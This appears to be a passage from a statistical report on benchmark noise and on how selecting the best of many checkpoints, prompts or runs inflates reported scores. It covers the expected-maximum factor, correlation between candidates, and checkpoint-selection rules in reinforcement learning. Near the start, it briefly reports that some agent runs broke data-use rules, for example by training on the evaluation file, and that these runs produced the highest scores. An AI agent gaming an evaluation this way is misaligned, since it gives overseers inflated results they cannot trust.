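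The median pairing's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Little of this variation came from the scoring, which used a million flights and had a standard error of about 0.0005. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to establish the differences they saw. Switching to a larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0091. This improvement was clear over all the runs, but when a single run of each model was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

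This variation is useful to a team that wants the finished program. Taking the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, improved the median result by 0.0081. The rejection step mattered a great deal because ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

### Differences between computer set-ups

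In Anthropic's tests of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose by 6 points when the limits on memory and processing power were removed. Infrastructure faults caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits, compared with 0.5% without limits. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these failures to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. The agent started to solve tasks it could not solve before only when the limits were raised further.

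Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and match. This advice is mainly for comparisons between organisations. If a team tests all its checkpoints on the same machines with the same limits, most errors from the set-up affect every checkpoint equally and don't change which one it chooses. The time of testing may be an exception. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure the effect. If a team tests each checkpoint as soon as training reaches it, these fluctuations would create differences between the checkpoints' scores.

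### Scores close to 100%

Noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, because p(1 − p) shrinks. On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error falls from 2.2 points at p = 0.5 to 1.3 at 0.9, 1.0 at 0.95 and 0.4 at 0.99. The repeated runs of AMC 2023 show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.2% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 91.5% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

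The gaps between models shrink as well, so choosing between them doesn't get easier. A model with a true ability of 99% makes half as many mistakes as one at 98%, but on 500 questions that means about five mistakes instead of ten. If the errors are independent, the 1-point gap is only 1.3 times its standard error.

Benchmark maintainers sometimes respond by removing the easiest tasks. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers dropped two tasks that the latest models solved in all five attempts. Removing a task that every candidate always solves lowers the scores and makes them look noisier. But the gaps between scores grow by the same factor as the noise, so the ranking is as reliable as before.

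### How many runs a small gain requires

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each agent a team needs to detect a true difference Δ when single runs have standard deviation σ:

r = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. With the smallest standard deviation measured, 0.7 points, the 2-point gain takes 2 runs and the 1-point gain takes 8. With the largest, 1.8 points, they take 13 and 51. If the team runs each agent only once at the median σ, an agent that is truly 2 points better still scores lower about one time in six, and one that is 1 point better about one time in three.

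For AIME 2024, where σ is 6.5 points, the formula gives 166 runs for detecting a 2-point gain and 663 for a 1-point gain. Each run has only 30 questions, so 166 runs produce about 5,000 answers, close to the 4,500 from 9 runs of SWE-bench Verified. The total number of answers matters much more than the number per run. Testing agents still takes a lot of compute, however. The trajectories in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged over 400,000 tokens each, and detecting a 1-point gain between two agents would take 36,000 trajectories.

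These calculations apply to one comparison that the team planned in advance, and they cover answer noise only, not question noise.

In the table, the noise after averaging is the single-run noise divided by the square root of the number of runs, except for the NVIDIA model, whose developers reported averaged results. The MATH500 figures are rough because they come from only three runs per model. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 row shows the theoretical maximum noise for its 89 tasks.

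| Benchmark | Questions | Single-run noise (standard deviation, points) | Noise after averaging (points) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, nine models | 30 | 3.2–7.7 | 1.0–2.4 (10 runs) | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| AIME 2024, NVIDIA | 30 | about 6–7 | 1.8 (16 runs), 1.2 (32), 0.7 (64) | Liu and colleagues |
| AMC 2023, nine models | 40 | 2.7–5.7 | 0.9–1.8 (10 runs) | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
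| MATH500, nine models | 500 | 0.2–1.4 | 0.1–0.8 (3 runs) | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 combinations | 500 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.2–0.6 (10 runs) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| OSWorld selection, GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1.8 | 0.8 (5 runs) | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| AgentLens index, GLM-5.1 | 32 | 0.9 | 0.4 (5 runs) | *AgentLens* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | at most 5.3 | at most 2.4 (5 runs) | calculated |
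| Flight-delay program, median pairing | 1 task | 1.1 (AUC × 100) | 0.15 (52 runs) | Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka |

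## How the inflation grows with the number of candidates and the noise

When all the candidates are equally good, the expected inflation is the noise e multiplied by a factor that depends only on K, the number of candidates. Real differences between the candidates reduce the inflation. A short extension of the formula gives the share of the winner's lead that is real.

### Equally able candidates

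Suppose that K candidates have the same true ability μ, and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation e. Candidate k then scores μ + e × Z_k, where Z_k is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The candidate with the largest Z wins, so on average the winning score is too high by

inflation = e × g(K), where g(K) = E[ max(Z₁, ..., Z_K) ]

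The winner's Z equals x when one candidate lands at x, with density φ(x), and the other K − 1 all land lower, with probability Φ(x)^(K−1). Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. Any of the K candidates can be the highest, so

g(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

For two candidates this is 1/√π, or 0.564. For three it is 3/(2√π), or 0.846, which is rounded to 0.85 at the top of Smith and Winkler's table. Larger values of K generally need numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values up to K = 200.

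| Candidates (K) | Factor g(K) | √(2 ln K) | Excess of √(2 ln K) over g(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 31% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |

With 20 equally good checkpoints and e = 2 points, for example, the winning score is on average 3.7 points too high.

The expression √(2 ln K), which many texts use in place of g(K), is an upper bound. For any t > 0, exp(t × maximum) can't exceed the sum of exp(t × Z_k) over all candidates, and each term in that sum has mean exp(t²/2). Jensen's inequality then gives g(K) ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2, and the right-hand side reaches its minimum of √(2 ln K) at t = √(2 ln K). The bound is too high because the sum includes the losing candidates' terms as well as the winner's. A team that used it to correct the best of five scores with e = 3 would subtract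 5.4 points instead of 3.5.

The error in √(2 ln K) shrinks very slowly as K grows. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, show that the formula is 11% too high for 10,000 candidates and 8% too high for a million. They advise against using it unless K is "fantastically large". They suggest instead the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.5615/K, which a spreadsheet's inverse normal function can compute. This value is 0.58 for two candidates, 1.91 for 20 and 2.28 for 50.

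The repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified allow a check on real data. Ten runs of one unchanged agent are ten candidates of equal ability, so the best run should beat the average by about 1.54 standard deviations. In nine of the 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best run was between 1.0 and 2.9 points above the average, with a mean of 1.96. The standard deviations of the nine averaged 1.33 points, so the formula predicts 2.05. (The nine leave out Qwen3-32B at its usual temperature in one scaffold and Devstral-2 at temperature 0 in both.)

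Individual combinations fit less well, with the best run's lead ranging from 1.0 to 1.8 standard deviations. Some spread is expected, because the best of ten normal scores varies by about half a standard deviation between sets. Bjarnason and colleagues also tested whether each set of runs was normally distributed. Eleven of the 12 sets passed, but a test on ten values detects only large departures from normality.

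### Slow growth with K, slow decline with n

Raising the number of candidates from 10 to 100 increases the inflation by about 60%. Doubling the inflation seen with 10 candidates would take nearly 600. The growth is slow because, under a normal distribution, errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. About one score in 44 is more than 2 standard errors too high, one in 741 is more than 3, and one in 31,600 is more than 4. Each additional standard error of inflation therefore takes many times more candidates than the one before.

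Errors with a different distribution could inflate the winning score much more. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) collects the worst cases. If the errors are independent and identically distributed but can have any shape, the factor can be as high as (K − 1)/√(2K − 1), a limit known since 1954. This limit is 3.0 for 20 candidates and 7.0 for 100, and it grows roughly with the square root of K. The factor reaches it only if the errors include rare but very large ones. Such errors almost never occur when a score averages hundreds of separate pass/fail marks, but they could be more common on a benchmark where many tasks pass or fail together.

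The number of questions, n, affects the inflation through e, which is inversely proportional to √n. Counting correct answers shows why the inflation doesn't shrink faster. Suppose 20 candidates each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. After 125 questions, the leader has about 10 more correct answers than its ability would predict. After 500 questions, the leader has about 21 more. The excess has doubled while the number of questions has quadrupled, so the inflation has halved, from 8.4 percentage points to 4.2.

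Each question adds less to the lead than the one before, because later luck is as likely to reduce a candidate's lead as to extend it. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) show in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that the first quarter of the questions produces half of the final excess in correct answers. With normal errors, the tenth question adds 16% as much as the first, and the 26th adds less than 10%. These proportions are the same for any number of candidates and any correlation between them.

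Real candidates tend to fail the same questions, which makes e smaller than in this example. For similar models scoring near 50% on 500 questions, Wang's rule of thumb gives e = 1.6 points, so the best of 20 equally good candidates would score 3.0 points too high. With 100 candidates, the inflation would be 4.0 points, and it would take a benchmark of about 900 questions to bring it back to 3.0. Xu and colleagues give the required number of questions as (δ/ε)², where ε is the inflation a team will accept and δ is the current inflation multiplied by √n. With 20 candidates, δ is 66 points, so reducing the inflation to 1 point would take about 4,400 questions.

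### When some candidates are really better

Checkpoints usually do differ in ability. Hu and Tang model this by letting true abilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Ability and error are independent, so their variances add, and a candidate's observed score has variance s² + e². The winner's average lead over the mean score of all the candidates is then

observed lead = g(K) × √(s² + e²)

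To find how much of the lead is real, consider the line that best predicts ability from score. Its slope is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score, or s²/(s² + e²), which is the reliability. So

real lead = reliability × observed lead

inflation = (1 − reliability) × observed lead = g(K) × e² / √(s² + e²)

The same slope applies to the winner even though luck helped it win. The scores alone decide which candidate wins, so someone who knows all the scores learns nothing more about the winner's ability from the fact that it won. Statisticians call multiplying by the reliability "shrinkage". Animal breeders have used the same equation since the 1930s to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

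Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints with s = 2 points and tests them on a small benchmark. With one answer per question, e = 6 points, which is roughly the noise on AIME 2024. Averaging r answers per question divides e by √r. The leads and the inflation in the table are in points, each rounded separately.

| Answers per question (r) | e | Observed lead | Reliability | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
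| 1 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 0.31 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.64 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| no limit | 0 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 0 |

With one answer per question, the winner's score is on average 1.87 × √(4 + 36), or 11.8 points, above the mean, and only 1.2 of those points reflect higher true ability. If the checkpoints' true abilities average 50%, the winning score averages 61.8%, but the winner's true ability averages 51.2%. With 16 answers per question, the winning score averages only 54.7%, but the winner's true ability averages 53.0%. The best of the 20 checkpoints has a true ability 3.7 points above the mean on average, so the average regret, the ability lost by choosing the wrong checkpoint, falls from 2.5 points to 0.7.

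In this example, cutting e to a quarter cuts the inflation to less than a sixth. The square-root rule holds when e is much larger than s, because the inflation is then close to g(K) × e. When e is much smaller than s, the inflation is close to g(K) × e²/s, which is inversely proportional to the number of answers. The formula for equally able candidates gives an upper limit on the inflation, because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the candidates, and when abilities differ, the candidate with the largest error doesn't always win.

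The reliability doesn't depend on K. If the team tested 100 checkpoints with one answer per question, the observed lead would rise from 11.8 to 15.9 points and the real part from 1.2 to 1.6. Testing more checkpoints inflates the winning score more, but it also finds a slightly better checkpoint.

For the same total number of answers, testing fewer checkpoints with more answers per question works better here, up to a point. The real lead is 1.8 points with 320 checkpoints and one answer per question, 2.7 with 80 checkpoints and four answers, 3.0 with 20 and 16, and 2.7 with 10 and 32. This comparison favours the larger pools because it assumes that every additional checkpoint is as different from the others as the first 20 were.

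These values of e include answer noise but not question noise. In Wang's comparison of two closely related training runs, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from single answers, which here would be 1 point. Including it would raise e only from 6.0 to 6.1 with one answer per question. With 16 answers per question, e would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 and the inflation from 1.7 points to 2.3, while the real lead would fall from 3.0 to 2.8. Even unlimited answers would leave an inflation of 0.8 points. Less closely related candidates would have more question noise.

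### Candidates that resemble one another

The errors of real candidates are correlated, because the candidates answer the same questions and often share most of their training. In the simplest case, every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part and an individual part, and if σ is the standard error of a single score, the individual part has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). As *The random analyst* (2026) shows for analysts who choose among many pipelines, the expected maximum shrinks by exactly this factor:

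inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × g(K)

For 20 equally good candidates and σ = 2.2 points, the inflation is 4.2 points with independent errors, 3.0 with a correlation ρ of 0.5 and 1.3 with a correlation of 0.9. These values come from the same formula as before, with e = σ√(1 − ρ). A team that has measured e by comparing candidates question by question should not correct for correlation again, because e already includes it.

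When the candidates' errors are highly correlated, the winning score is less biased but its error is less predictable. With independent errors, the best of 20 scores is reliably too high, and its error varies by only about 1.2 points from one benchmark to another. With a correlation of 0.9, the error is much smaller on average but varies by about 2.2 points, because the winning score includes all of the error that the candidates share.

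The correlation between checkpoints' errors usually varies from pair to pair. Suppose there are 12 training runs with five checkpoints each. If checkpoints from the same run had identical errors, there would be only 12 different errors, and the inflation would be g(12)e = 1.63e, where e is the noise of one checkpoint. If all 60 errors were independent, it would be g(60)e = 2.32e. With positive correlations within runs, the inflation is between these two values, so a fivefold uncertainty about the number of independent candidates changes the result by at most 42%.

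Some researchers replace K with an effective number of candidates. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated searches for trading strategies, computes two such measures, including the Kish size, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average correlation. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) uses the participation ratio, K² divided by the sum of all squared entries in the correlation matrix. Both formulas give K when the candidates are independent and approach 1 as they become identical.

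Neither the Kish size nor the participation ratio can replace K in the table of factors. For 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the Kish size is 2.0 and the participation ratio is 3.9. But the inflation is √0.5 × 2.51, or 1.77 standard errors, which is what 16 independent candidates would produce. As K grows, the Kish size levels off at 1/ρ and the participation ratio at 1/ρ², while the inflation keeps rising.

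*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured the effect with pools of 105 to 111 prompts, two small language models and three text-classification tasks. It varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and test questions from 20 to 200. The inflation grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, a task that separates subjective sentences from objective ones. The effective number of prompts was only about 1.5 to 3.5, both when estimated by the participation ratio and when worked back from the observed inflation.

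These results are hard to reconcile if the effective number goes into the exact formula. With 100 questions, a score's standard error is at most 5 points, so an inflation of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors, which is what the formula gives for about 16 independent candidates. Three or four candidates would give at most about 5 points. The preprint's corrections use a union bound, probably √(2 ln K), which gives 1.58 for K = 3.5, while the exact factor is about 0.94. Using this larger factor would partly make up for an effective number that is too low. With the full number of prompts, nothing offsets the larger factor, and in the preprint this correction overshot so badly that making no correction was better.

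The preprint also compared prompts by origin. The effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number for prompts written by a language model, and 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. The authors had expected the opposite. The difference may come partly from group size. If any two prompts have a correlation of 0.7, the participation ratio is 18% of the actual number in a group of 10 but only 3% in a group of 60. An effective number can't be less than 1, so a share of 1.7% requires at least 59 prompts, which would leave at most 52 for the other two groups together.

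When a team estimates the noise from the spread of its candidates' scores, near-copies also make that estimate too low, because they score alike and shrink the spread. A search could therefore make its own threshold easier to pass by producing many near-copies, which would lower both the effective number of candidates and the measured spread. For this reason, *Can a search hold its own bar?* uses the full number of candidates while a search is running.

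### Unequal noise

If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the noisy ones win too often and their winning scores are the most inflated. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but one has noise of 6 points and the other 2. Each wins half the time. On average, the noisier candidate's score is 4.5 points too high when it wins, and the other's is 0.5 points too high when it wins.

With more than two candidates, the noisier ones also win more often. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints with one answer per question (e = 6) and ten with nine answers per question (e = 2). If all 20 are equally good, one of the ten noisier checkpoints scores highest about 96% of the time. The average inflation is about 9.3 points, compared with 8.4 if the same total variance were split equally among the 20 candidates.

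When some scores are noisier than others, the highest score is no longer the best guide to ability. The reliability of each candidate's score is s²/(s² + e_k²), where e_k is the noise in that score. With s = 2, this is 0.1 for checkpoints with one answer per question and 0.5 for those with nine. A one-answer checkpoint that scores 10 points above the average has an expected real lead of 1.0 points. A nine-answer checkpoint that scores only 3 points above the average has an expected real lead of 1.5 points, so it is the better choice.

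Noise can differ between candidates even when a team tests them all in the same way, as it did between the models on *Claw-Eval*. Hu and Tang point out that when a team compares new versions with the current one, the measured gain is noisier for a version that changes many answers than for one that changes few.

### Skewed abilities

The formula for the real lead assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. In practice, a pool may contain several good candidates and a few very bad ones. The bad ones increase s, and therefore the reliability, but they have no chance of winning, and only differences among the leading candidates help to identify the best one.

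Suppose 18 of 20 checkpoints are equally good and the other two are 10 points worse, which makes s = 3. With e = 1.5, the reliability is 0.8, and the formula predicts an inflation of 1.3 points. But only the 18 equal checkpoints have a realistic chance of winning, so the inflation is 1.82 × 1.5, or 2.7 points. The winner's observed lead over the average of all 20 is 3.7 points. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives an estimated real lead of 3.0 points, but the real lead is only 1.0. Hu and Tang found this pattern when language models rewrote their own instructions, since a few disastrous rewrites made the normal model overestimate the reliability.

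The error is in the opposite direction when one candidate is far better than the rest. Most of that candidate's lead is real, so shrinking it by the same proportion as any other lead would reduce it too much.

### Ceilings and ties

Benchmark scores move in steps, but this hardly affects the inflation when scores are near the middle of the range. For 20 candidates with independent scores and a true ability of 50% on a 30-question test, the normal formula gives an inflation of 17.0 percentage points, and an exact binomial calculation gives 16.9.

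The normal formula fails when true ability is close to 100%. If 20 candidates each have a true ability of 99% and the test has 100 questions, the formula gives an average winning score of 100.9%, which is impossible. Each candidate has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so at least one of the 20 almost always gets one, and the inflation is 1.0 points, the most possible when scores can't exceed 100%.

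About seven of these candidates will typically tie for first place. Choosing among them at random, or by cost or speed, neither adds nor removes inflation, because luck has raised all the tied scores. Xu and colleagues therefore base their correction on leaderboard position, average over every possible order of the tied models, and give joint leaders the same adjustment.

### Choosing by several benchmarks

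A team that tests every checkpoint on several benchmarks can choose the one with the highest average score. If B benchmarks have independent errors of equal size e, the noise of the average is e/√B. Averaging four benchmarks therefore halves the inflation for equally able candidates, compared with using one.

When abilities differ, the gain from averaging benchmarks depends on whether the same checkpoints do well on all of them. Suppose s = 2 and e = 6 on each of four benchmarks. If each checkpoint has the same advantage or disadvantage on all four, averaging leaves s at 2 and reduces e to 3. The result is the same as with four answers per question, a real lead of 2.1 points and an inflation of 4.7. If ability on one benchmark is unrelated to ability on another, s also falls, to 1. The reliability stays at 0.10, and the winner's average leads by 5.9 points, of which 0.6 are real.

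The inflation is larger if a team reports the highest score on each benchmark, whichever checkpoint achieved it. Each of the four scores is then inflated by 10.6 points, the full amount for a best-of-20 choice, and so is their average. The four scores may also come from different checkpoints, in which case no single model has the abilities they suggest.

The inflation grows further if the team publishes only the most flattering benchmark score. With 20 equally good checkpoints and four benchmarks, the team is choosing the largest of 80 leads instead of 20, so the factor rises from 1.87 to 2.43. If all the errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint's scores on the other three benchmarks are on average only about 0.03e too low, because none of them was the largest lead.

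## Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

During a training run, the program saves checkpoints regularly, and the team scores them on a benchmark and keeps one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of training methods for maths and programming, scored its runs every 20 steps, so a 680-step run had 34 scores to choose from. Some training programs store only the highest-scoring checkpoint so far and overwrite it whenever a later one does better.

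A best-so-far score never falls. If the model has stopped improving and e, the noise that differs between checkpoints, is 1.5 points, the best score is on average 2.3 points too high after 10 evaluations and 3.4 points too high after 50. On a plot, this looks like slow progress. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues note in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers typically draw learning curves this way, using the version they rate best at each stage.

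### Five selection rules

| Rule | Inflation of the reported score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | None, if the scores did not decide when training stopped | Ability may have declined by then |
| Fixed budget: the same step in every run | None, if the team chose the step in advance | The step may suit one recipe better than another |
| Peak on the reported benchmark | Yes | Luck and real quality are mixed together |
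| Separate peak for each benchmark | Yes, and usually more | No single checkpoint may have all the reported scores |
| Peak on held-out questions | None on the reported questions | A noisy held-out test can pick a poor checkpoint |

A team that stops training when the scores look good has selected a checkpoint by its scores, even if it reports the last checkpoint.

Most of the evidence below comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* says that most papers that train reasoning models this way don't state how they chose the checkpoint. It cites a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, for the point that the highest score in a training run is biased upward.

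### Similar neighbours and fresh luck

Checkpoints a few steps apart have nearly the same weights, so their true abilities usually differ little. Suppose the true abilities of the last 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and e is 1.6 points. Wang's rule gives about that value of e for similar models scoring near 50% on 500 questions. The winner's score then leads the average by 3.1 points, by the formula for unequal candidates, but its true ability is only 0.3 points above average.

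The kind of noise determines whether evaluating more often adds chances of a lucky score. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same questions right, so they share most of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. If the answers involve no random sampling, a checkpoint saved halfway between two others adds very little further chance of a lucky score. Treating 40 such checkpoints as independent would greatly overestimate how much selection inflates the best score.

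Answer noise, however, changes with every evaluation because the model samples new answers. In the two SWE-bench runs that Wang compared, nearly all the noise came from the answers. With such noise, evaluating 40 equally good checkpoints instead of 20 would raise the inflation by 16%, while using the same compute to sample twice as many answers from each of the 20 would lower it by 29%. Frequent evaluation is still useful when ability changes quickly, because a team might otherwise fail to save a good checkpoint.

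Ability also follows a path during training, whereas the simple formula treats abilities as randomly scattered. Early checkpoints are usually too weak to get the top score, so they count towards K but add little to the inflation. Late checkpoints can be much worse than earlier ones. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an existing method called ARPO to train a model to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. The model's average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 57.9% before training, 62.9% at step 15 and 35.0% at step 78. Each score is based on 240 answers, so a fall of 28 points can't be sampling luck.

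In the same study, one variant of the method rewarded a question-answering model for finding relevant facts but had no separate reward for giving an answer. From step 330 to the end of training, the model ran three searches on every validation question and scored 0%. The checkpoint from step 80, which the researchers had picked using separate questions, scored 36.9%.

### Twenty-four runs under three rules

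*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* directly compares selection rules. The researchers trained three models on maths and on programming with four methods each, for 24 runs in all. For each evaluation, they averaged three test scores, which came from three benchmarks for maths and from the easy, medium and hard parts of one benchmark for programming. The main results use the single checkpoint with the highest average. The researchers then recalculated every result using each test's peak score separately, and again using a fixed budget for all the runs in a group.

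Separate peaks raised the average by 0.52 points over a single peak. The gain over the fixed budget is less clear. The paper reports gains of 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for its own, and its wording attributes them to separate peaks. On that reading, a single peak would score about 1.3 points above the fixed budget. If the figures were meant for a single peak, it scores 1.7 to 2.0 points above.

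Inflation may not explain the whole gap, since some runs could really have been better at their peak than at the fixed step. All three sets of results come from the same validation scores, with no fresh test of the chosen checkpoints. A fresh test was impossible for the maths runs of two of the three models, because the researchers had turned off checkpoint saving and only log entries remain.

A rough calculation can still estimate how much of the gap is luck. Suppose the checkpoints near the peak are equally good, and the noise on the three tests is independent and equally large. Averaging three tests divides the noise by √3, so choosing a separate peak for each test inflates the average score √3 times as much as choosing a single peak by the average. If the extra 0.52 points from separate peaks are all luck, then luck adds 0.52/(√3 − 1), or about 0.7 points, to the score at the single peak.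 That is about half of the 1.3-point gap, and the other half would be a real difference in ability. If the model really peaks at different times on different tests, the share of luck is smaller.

The paper's main conclusion held because one of its own methods had the highest maths average for all three models under every rule. Smaller leads disappeared at the fixed budget. On maths with the OLMo model, the paper's two methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their peaks, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed budget. On programming with the Qwen model, one of the new methods led by 0.4 points at the peaks, but an older method led at the fixed budget. Overall, peak selection raised the older methods' scores slightly more than the new methods' scores.

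The runs also differed in length, so some methods had more chances at a lucky high score. On OLMo maths, the shortest run had 17 evaluations and the longest had 23. If the checkpoints were equally good and the noise was independent, going from 17 to 23 evaluations would raise the inflation by only about 8%, and the method with the shortest run still had the highest peak.

### Peak and final checkpoints in ALFWorld

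ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on it for 500 steps with each of two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. They picked each run's peak from a single round of games of a kind seen in training, then tested the chosen checkpoint 16 times on 128 unseen games. They ran the same test on the final checkpoints, and repeated it eight times for the two earlier ones.

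| Checkpoint | GRPO (success on unseen games) | RLOO (success on unseen games) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 150 | 69.8% | 79.2% |
| Step 280 | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Peak (step 460 in both runs) | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| Final (step 500) | 81.1% | 87.6% |

The unseen games played no part in choosing the checkpoints, so luck in the selection games can't inflate these scores. The peak and final scores each have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so GRPO's fall of 6.3 points in 40 steps was a real loss of ability on these 128 games. RLOO's peak checkpoint scored 1.7 points lower than its final one. The ranking of the algorithms therefore depends on the selection rule, with GRPO ahead by 1.5 points at the peaks and RLOO ahead by 6.5 at the end.

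Neither comparison settles which algorithm is better. Each algorithm had only one training run, and if ability can change by 6 points in 40 steps, the result depends heavily on when training stopped. Repeating the games 16 times makes each checkpoint's score precise but doesn't show how a second run would have turned out.

A single noisy evaluation can also lead to a bad choice. In a 200-step RLOO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint recorded as the peak, from step 150, had a success rate of 75.8% over four repetitions, about 11 points below the final checkpoint's 86.9%.

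The rule for choosing a checkpoint can change the size of an improvement without changing which method is ahead. Chen and colleagues compared their method with GiGPO, an existing one, at six points in a 500-step run of the smaller model. Their method led by 0.8 points at step 200 and by 10.0 at the end. GiGPO peaked at 90.2% at step 200 and the new method at 96.9% at step 500, so the gap between the peaks was 6.7 points. The researchers reported the final gap, as they had decided to do in advance.

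For the maths runs with Python, they reported peak scores on the test problems themselves. They evaluated four methods at steps 5, 10 and 15, with four answers to each of 60 AIME problems. Each method's best score exceeded the average of its three scores by 0.9 to 3.9 points, with a mean of 2.3. If half the variance of a single mark is answer variance, as in Wang's model of similar candidates, each score has about 2.2 points of answer noise. The best of three equally good checkpoints would then exceed their average by about 1.9 points, so luck alone could explain most of the excess.

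The largest improvement in that experiment came from adding the new reward to AEPO, an existing method. This raised AEPO's best score by 4.2 points, from 63.3% to 67.5%, but its average over the three checkpoints by only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues publish all 12 scores and state that the best scores are not independent test estimates. They also cite precedents, including Phi-4-reasoning, whose developers selected a checkpoint by its best AIME 2024 score.

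### When testing finds a better checkpoint

Echevarrieta and colleagues studied how good the choice of checkpoint was separately from how accurate the winning score was. They trained small control programs, not language models, on seven simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. They used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with 30 training seeds per task. In reinforcement learning, the program at any given moment in training is called a policy. To measure each policy's true quality, they ran it from 500 fixed starting positions that no selection rule had used.

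One study compared three rules for choosing a policy from a training run. The first kept the last policy, and the second kept the policy with the best results over 50 recent training attempts. The third tested policies on separate validation attempts, five at a time, which took about 20% as much computation as the learning itself.

To measure how far a run had slipped from its best, they defined degradation as

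degradation = (best − last) / (best − min(last, average so far))

where min means the lower of the two values. Degradation is 0 if the last policy is the best so far, and 1 if the last policy is no better than the average of all policies so far. In the table, low means below 0.25 and high means 0.75 or more. The comparisons leave out ties.

| Comparison | Low degradation | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
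| Validation picks a better policy than keeping the last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation picks a better policy than training results | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training results pick a better policy than keeping the last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Five attempts would give a poor estimate of the chosen policy's performance, but they were enough to improve the choice. Training results worked less well. They mix attempts by several successive policies, and they can overstate performance because the training algorithm has already used the same attempts to adjust the policy.

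These percentages count every win, however small. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy in the run to 1 for the best, the median last policy scored above 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations of task and training stage. Echevarrieta and colleagues conclude that the last policy is good enough when a run hardly degrades, and that validation is worth the effort when it does. A team doesn't know in advance which kind of run it will have, though a few well-spaced evaluations would reveal a collapse like ARPO's.

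In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that a small test of language models picked the right checkpoint almost every time. They trained one small model in three separate runs and chose among the starting model and the checkpoints from steps 10, 50 and 250. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The selection set had 64 prompts, with 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt. Across the three runs, with four ways of sampling the answers and two repetitions, this made 72 selections. They checked each selection on 64 separate prompts, with 64 answers per prompt from every candidate.

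In 71 of the 72 selections, the chosen checkpoint was also the best on the larger test. In the other, the chosen checkpoint was an estimated 0.151 points worse than the best one on the grading scale. That gap is substantial, because the total improvement from the start to step 250 was 0.32 to 0.35 points.

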